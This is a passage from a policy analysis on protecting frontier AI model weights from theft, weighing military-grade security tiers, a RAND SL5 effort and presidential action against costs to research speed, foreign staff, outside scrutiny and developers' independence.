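The argument for treating AI developers like defense sites predates the current programs. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, criticizes developers for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" even though they believed their technology would become the most powerful weapon America had ever built. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that a theft could wipe out the lead over Chinese models, which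 experts had estimated at only seven to ten months.

#### Military-grade security

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, has one of the more detailed plans. He is a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, which makes him an unusual advocate for more of it. He would sort models into three tiers:

- Low-risk models would stay unregulated, with a little public disclosure.
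- Developers of intermediate models would have to publish safety information but keep weights and new methods secret.
- High-risk models would need government-audited data centers, cleared staff and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets.

His best argument is that a private company can't be expected to defeat a foreign intelligence service by itself. He cites a claim in a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a data center. He also points out that secure buildings take years to build, while models improve in months, so a government that waits for a theft before acting will act too late.

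A new classification system would avoid the ownership test, if Congress passed it. Arnold compares developers to private nuclear facilities, but his plan doesn't cover armed guards, the kind of attacker they must be able to defeat, or their right to use force. This protection is one of the main things that sets those facilities apart. Corvane could meet all his conditions for a high-risk model with two unarmed guards at the gate.

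#### A sprint to SL5

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting weights, has proposed a government-backed sprint toward SL5. The proposal is attractive because work could start before anyone settles whether weights should be secret by law. Engineers could develop shielded server halls and better hardware now, and AI developers could use them under whatever rules come later. The long lead times in the SL5 draft are a reason to start now. Guards could be added later, but Congress might take years to change their legal powers, which is a reason to start on those changes early too.

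#### Action by the president

*After Mythos*, a playbook by Rosen and Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues for a response that looks beyond any single model. They wrote it after Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI reportedly had a model with similar abilities soon afterward. Performance is estimated to double every four months, so they have a good case that security rules written for one dangerous model would soon be out of date.

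Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat developers' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. This makes economic sense. If someone steals Corvane's weights, Corvane loses money, but the public could suffer a cyberattack that costs far more. A company that considers only its own losses will buy too little protection.

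Presidential action is also faster than legislation, but it would be a weak way to provide armed protection because the guards' legal powers would still depend on legislation.

### Slower research

Tighter security takes time away from research. Anybody who could access OpenAI's code could also see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. That is risky, but it also makes it easier for researchers to build on their colleagues' work. In August 2026, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers from improving products to working on security infrastructure. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

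Advocates reply that speed is worth little if a rival can steal the result. This argument is persuasive for measures that do little to slow research, such as restricting who can read the code, but less so for full classification. If the American lead is seven to ten months, a security regime that delayed research by half a year would use up most of it.

Arnold proposes that the government share the cost as a "strategic co-investment." The funding would pay for buildings and guards, but it would not make up for the months engineers spend waiting for clearances.

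### Foreign employees

The alleged bugging of OpenAI's headquarters has increased the pressure on foreign staff. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, called foreign nationals' access to sensitive information at AI companies a national security threat. The article also mentions a former Google engineer convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China.

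A rule that only US citizens could work on advanced models would have kept out the accused OpenAI engineer, who is a Saudi citizen and a permanent US resident. It would also keep out many honest people, some of whom might go to work for foreign competitors. Citizenship is also not a reliable test of loyalty. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, both American citizens with high clearances, spied for Moscow for years.

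Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) recommend tighter controls on what employees can access. This is a better first step, since it limits the damage any one employee can do, regardless of nationality. Arnold would also require clearances only for high-risk models. But companies most want their best researchers to work on those models, so exempting other models may not help much.

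### Less outside scrutiny

Secrecy can keep people from noticing that a model is dangerous. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that the public, policymakers and outside auditors already can't see the risks of models that companies use only internally. If the government classified such a model, independent researchers would need a clearance and a reason to know about it, and might not be free to publish their findings.

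*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government still had not published its testing framework in mid-October 2026, leaving it unclear which models were covered and who could read the rules. Conner describes the system as licensing in all but name.

Arnold proposes keeping most AI development open and limiting secrecy to the most dangerous models and methods. AI Frontiers proposes increasing both protection and oversight of internal models. The two proposals are compatible if secrecy covers the weights but not the safety findings. An auditor can report that a model helps with bioweapons without sharing the model. Classification rules forbid officials from using secrecy to hide crimes or embarrassment, but outsiders can hardly enforce this without knowing what is being hidden.

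### Dependence on official favor

A developer that relies on the government for security has to stay on good terms with it. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to stop the government from using an AI system its personnel depend on. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many saw this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

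Suppose Corvane refuses to let the Pentagon use its model for a certain kind of surveillance, and the Pentagon cancels its contracts. If Corvane has no other classified work, DCSA can end its clearance. The inspections and required alarm responses would then stop, although foreign spies would want the weights as much as before.

Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects the government to take more control of AI and thinks some of its security worries are justified. He fears that control will end up with intelligence agencies and "capricious political appointees," so he wants security measures that distribute some of the power. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, takes the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's two models as a sign that the government needs milder options.

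Advocates of strong security could answer much of this objection by asking for a law with published requirements and a right of appeal. Corvane would then still be inspected and still have to protect the weights after a quarrel with the Pentagon. Of the options, RAND's government-enforced standards come closest to such a law, but they would also cost the industry the most.
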